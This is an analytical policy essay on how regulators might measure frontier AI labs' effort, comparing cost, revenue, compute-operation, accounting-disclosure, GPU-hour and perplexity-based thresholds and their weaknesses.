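The amount of compute that a dollar threshold corresponds to also depends on the price of chips. If a training run achieves a third of an H100's full speed, 10²⁶ operations take 10,000 chips a whole year, or about 88 million chip-hours. At $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, that costs $131m to $263m, so today a model that exceeded SB 1047's operations threshold would usually have exceeded its $100m cost threshold too. But at $2 an hour, and with chips' performance per dollar improving by 49% a year, the cost would fall from $175m to $100m in about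 17 months. After that, the cost threshold would start to exempt models above 10²⁶ operations. The rise in rental prices during 2026 had the opposite effect. After a 30% increase, runs that are 23% smaller reach the same dollar threshold, although the models are no more capable.

### Company revenue

One advantage of the $500m revenue test is that revenue is the same whether a company expenses or capitalises training. Revenue also appears in audited accounts, and a company can't easily understate it to a regulator while reporting a higher figure to investors.

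Accountants have to decide whose revenue a sale is. Suppose a cloud company sells $600m of a lab's services to its own customers and keeps $150m. Under US rules, the lab records $600m if it controls the service before the customer gets it, and $450m if the cloud company does. Only the first figure is above the threshold. Both state laws refer to "gross" revenue, which suggests the larger figure applies, but a lab that recorded $450m could argue that it never received the other $150m.

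The bigger problem is that revenue is a poor guide to how capable a lab's models are. The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a lab whose revenue jumped from $100m in 2026 to $1bn in 2027 would not count as large until 2028. A lab with billions from investors and no product would stay below the threshold indefinitely. Z.ai and MiniMax were far below it in 2025, when both were spending much more on research than they earned in revenue. Revenue from affiliates counts, so a small lab inside a large group is over the threshold from the start.

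### Computing operations

A count of operations doesn't depend on who owns the chips or what they cost, but companies still have to decide which operations to include. Under SB 53, the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other major changes, but not separate experiments. The preamble to the EU AI Act refers broadly to activities meant to improve a model before release, such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data, so it is less clear whether experiments count.

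The imaginary lab spends three times as much on experiments as on the final run. If its final run took 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the model would be below the US threshold. Counting experiments in the same proportion would bring the total to 1.6 × 10²⁶, well above it.

Efficiency gains are a more serious difficulty, because they can make a model more capable without using more operations. According to Faisal (2026), *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Anthropic's co-founders disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. Anthropic would presumably remain a frontier developer under the state laws, since one model above that threshold is enough. But the duties for each new frontier model would not apply to the models below it. The EU threshold is ten times lower, so it would cover any of these models that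 took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The cost of the final training run is a poor guide to a lab's investment. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $175m, or 3–4% of what Anthropic spent on research compute in the first half of 2026.

### What company disclosures give a regulator

A regulator who wants to monitor the whole research effort rather than a single training run can start with what listed companies already have to publish. Two US accounting rules are the most useful for this.

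FASB's segment rules apply to each part of a business whose results the top decision-maker reviews separately. Since 2024, companies have had to report the main expenses that this person regularly sees for each segment, even if the company has only one. So if a lab's chief executive gets a monthly figure for compute, investors should see compute spending in the company's annual accounts. But segments depend on how managers organise their own reports, so a lab inside a larger group may not be one, as at Alphabet.

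The second rule is the new FASB standard, which will require companies to show how much employee pay and depreciation each main expense heading includes. Companies can describe the remaining expenses in words. For companies with calendar financial years, the standard applies first to annual reports for 2027 and then to quarterly reports. International rules will require a similar breakdown from 2027.

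The imaginary lab's third-year research expense would look like this, if it expensed all its data:

| $ billion | Rented chips | Owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Employee pay | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Depreciation | 0 | 3.0 |
| Remainder, described in words | 7.0 | 2.5 |
| Total research expense | 9.0 | 7.5 |
| Actual cost of research compute | 6.0 | 4.5 |

A regulator could tell that the lab renting its chips spent at most $7bn on research compute. That limit is 17% too high because it includes $1bn spent on data. For the lab that owns its chips, the regulator could put the figure between $3bn and $5.5bn. These limits are much tighter than those outsiders have today for labs inside large corporate groups, but they don't separate experiments from final training runs, or safety research from work on more capable models.

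The reports also come late. Anthropic published its third-quarter figures 33 days after the quarter ended, which is quick for company reporting. A training run that began in early July could have finished before anyone outside the company saw what it cost.

A proposed second RAISE Act in New York would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors and could limit the computing resources that AI companies use, according to StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). Regulators could not rely on company accounts to enforce such a limit, because the accounts don't record how much computing went to each purpose.

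### Reporting GPU-hours

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs measure this directly, in GPU-hours, another name for chip-hours. The scheme has four steps:

1. The lab logs every job on its chips, with the type of chip, the time, who ran the job and the code, data or model it used.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and sorts the jobs by purpose. It also estimates how much capacity sat idle.
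3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with its method, its conversion ratios and an estimate of its error rate.
4. An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

The central category is "capabilities" compute, meaning any computing that helps make models more capable. It includes experiments, training, preparing data and the lab's own use of AI for such work. If a project serves both safety and capabilities, it counts as capabilities. Dean and Larsen give an invented example of a disclosure:

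| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Customer use that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Other customer use | 19% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

These categories don't match the accounting ones. A lab's R&D expense combines the first and fifth rows, and the lab may treat the cost of idle chips as overhead. Measured in money, an hour on a chip under an expensive short-term contract also counts for more than the same hour under a long-term one. Measuring in GPU-hours removes that distortion, along with the differences between renting and owning. Converting to H100-equivalents still requires some judgement, since a newer chip may be three times as fast at one task and five times as fast at another, so the disclosure includes the ratios.

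The scheme would give a regulator more information than company accounts can. Anthropic's filings show only that research took between 50% and 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method would not be reliable enough to verify a slowdown, but that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6%. They reached that figure by reasoning, without a trial at a lab. If it means six percentage points of total compute, the audited method would be accurate enough to show whether research takes most of a lab's computing, but less suitable for enforcing a low limit. In the blog version of the proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap on capabilities research. A lab that reported 15% might then be using 21%, two fifths more than the cap allows.

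They estimate that such a cap, starting in January 2027, would delay by about a year the point at which AI rapidly accelerates its own development. The estimate is rough, and they say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

The scheme's direct costs would be the logging system, the staff who check how software has sorted the jobs, and auditors with access to a lab's internal records. The logging system would probably cost the least, because labs already need to track who is using scarce chips. Sorting jobs is harder, because Dean and Larsen concede that "capabilities" has no crisp definition. The scheme would also hurt labs commercially, since rivals could tell from a fortnightly report when a lab was moving computing from customers to research.

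Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues for accepting these costs because almost any restriction on AI research, including one that doesn't mention compute, is hard to verify while some of a lab's chips go unmonitored. Anthropic has taken a first step with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. The company plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor such figures.

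Dean and Larsen want the disclosures to carry legal weight, so they suggest that labs include them first in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial reports or mandatory regulatory filings. A GPU-hour table in an annual report would show how a lab splits its compute between research and inference, which outsiders now have to estimate.

### Perplexity as a yardstick for limits

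Spending and GPU-hours measure the inputs to a model. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and whose trend METR analysed. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of one half has a perplexity of 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely options. Its log-perplexity, using natural logarithms, is 0.69.

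GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models are below 0.8, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree not to cross a common limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. He gave no figure for the first limit and no starting date, but *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him as expecting further transformative capabilities at about 0.68 to 0.70. At the rate METR measured after February 2026, going from 0.80 to 0.70 would take about eight months, compared with four and a half years at the earlier rate.

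In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, argued for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want labs to put safeguards in place before each step up in capability.

Perplexity doesn't depend on any accounting rule, and it captures efficiency gains that a count of operations misses. A member of METR quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase considers it a better guide than compute alone for that reason. But scores aren't directly comparable between labs, because labs split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total log-perplexity of 800. A lab that splits the passage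 into 1,000 tokens scores 0.80, and one that splits it into 1,300 scores 0.62. The second model would seem to have already passed Pachocki's window. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this, provided that labs also tested their models on the same text.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, supports sharing the data but objects to using it as the basis for a limit, mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning. As Faisal reports, three OpenAI models had almost the same score after pretraining, between 0.902 and 0.904, but very different abilities on Anthropic's version of the Epoch AI index:

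| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 equals about a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent pace. A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's further objections that labs would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways of training.

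Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, found that open-weight models with the same perplexity improved 52% as fast as the best open-weight models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same is true at the leading labs, a limit could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it is, and labs that could no longer improve pretraining would presumably put more effort into everything else.

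Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) accept most of these criticisms in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* but would still adopt the limit. They think an outside body could fairly easily build a shared test set, though Pachocki didn't name a body to run it. They worry more that labs would accumulate unused research while the limit held and then catch up quickly once it was lifted.

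Kaplan would replace the single number with three measures: a score for finished models, tests of whether models can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. This seems better for setting limits on capability, because each measure covers something that perplexity leaves out. The estimate of research speedup would probably still need spending or GPU-hour data, since a lab can also speed up its research by buying more computing power.

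### Where regulators need figures in money

Income tax depends on profit, and with AI models it is difficult to decide which country the profit belongs to. If the imaginary lab sold its research and model to its Irish subsidiary for the $8bn they cost, and the subsidiary then earned $20bn from them, $12bn of profit would move to Ireland. Tax authorities generally require companies to use the price that an unrelated buyer would have paid, so they need a value for the model as well as its cost.

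Competition authorities also rely mainly on monetary figures. To decide which mergers to examine, the EU starts from the companies' turnover, while the US looks at the value of the deal and, for smaller deals, at each side's sales and assets. A lab that has expensed all its training can report low sales and assets while owning a valuable model, so the deal's value is the more reliable test. To judge whether a lab is selling below cost to drive out rivals, authorities usually compare its prices with the costs that rise with each sale. Those costs include inference compute but not past training, so the result depends on how the lab divides its compute between the two, and hardly at all on whether it capitalises its models.

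For financial stability, the important figures are what companies owe, when they owe it and who loses if they can't pay. Anthropic's payments due in the twelve months from October 2026 slightly exceed its annualised third-quarter revenue, but it also has well over $100bn in cash, so these payments are not the main risk. A financial supervisor would look harder at the hundreds of billions of dollars due later, and at the suppliers and lenders that have borrowed or given guarantees relying on those payments. Much of this is missing from balance sheets, so supervisors would have to collect the figures from the lenders.
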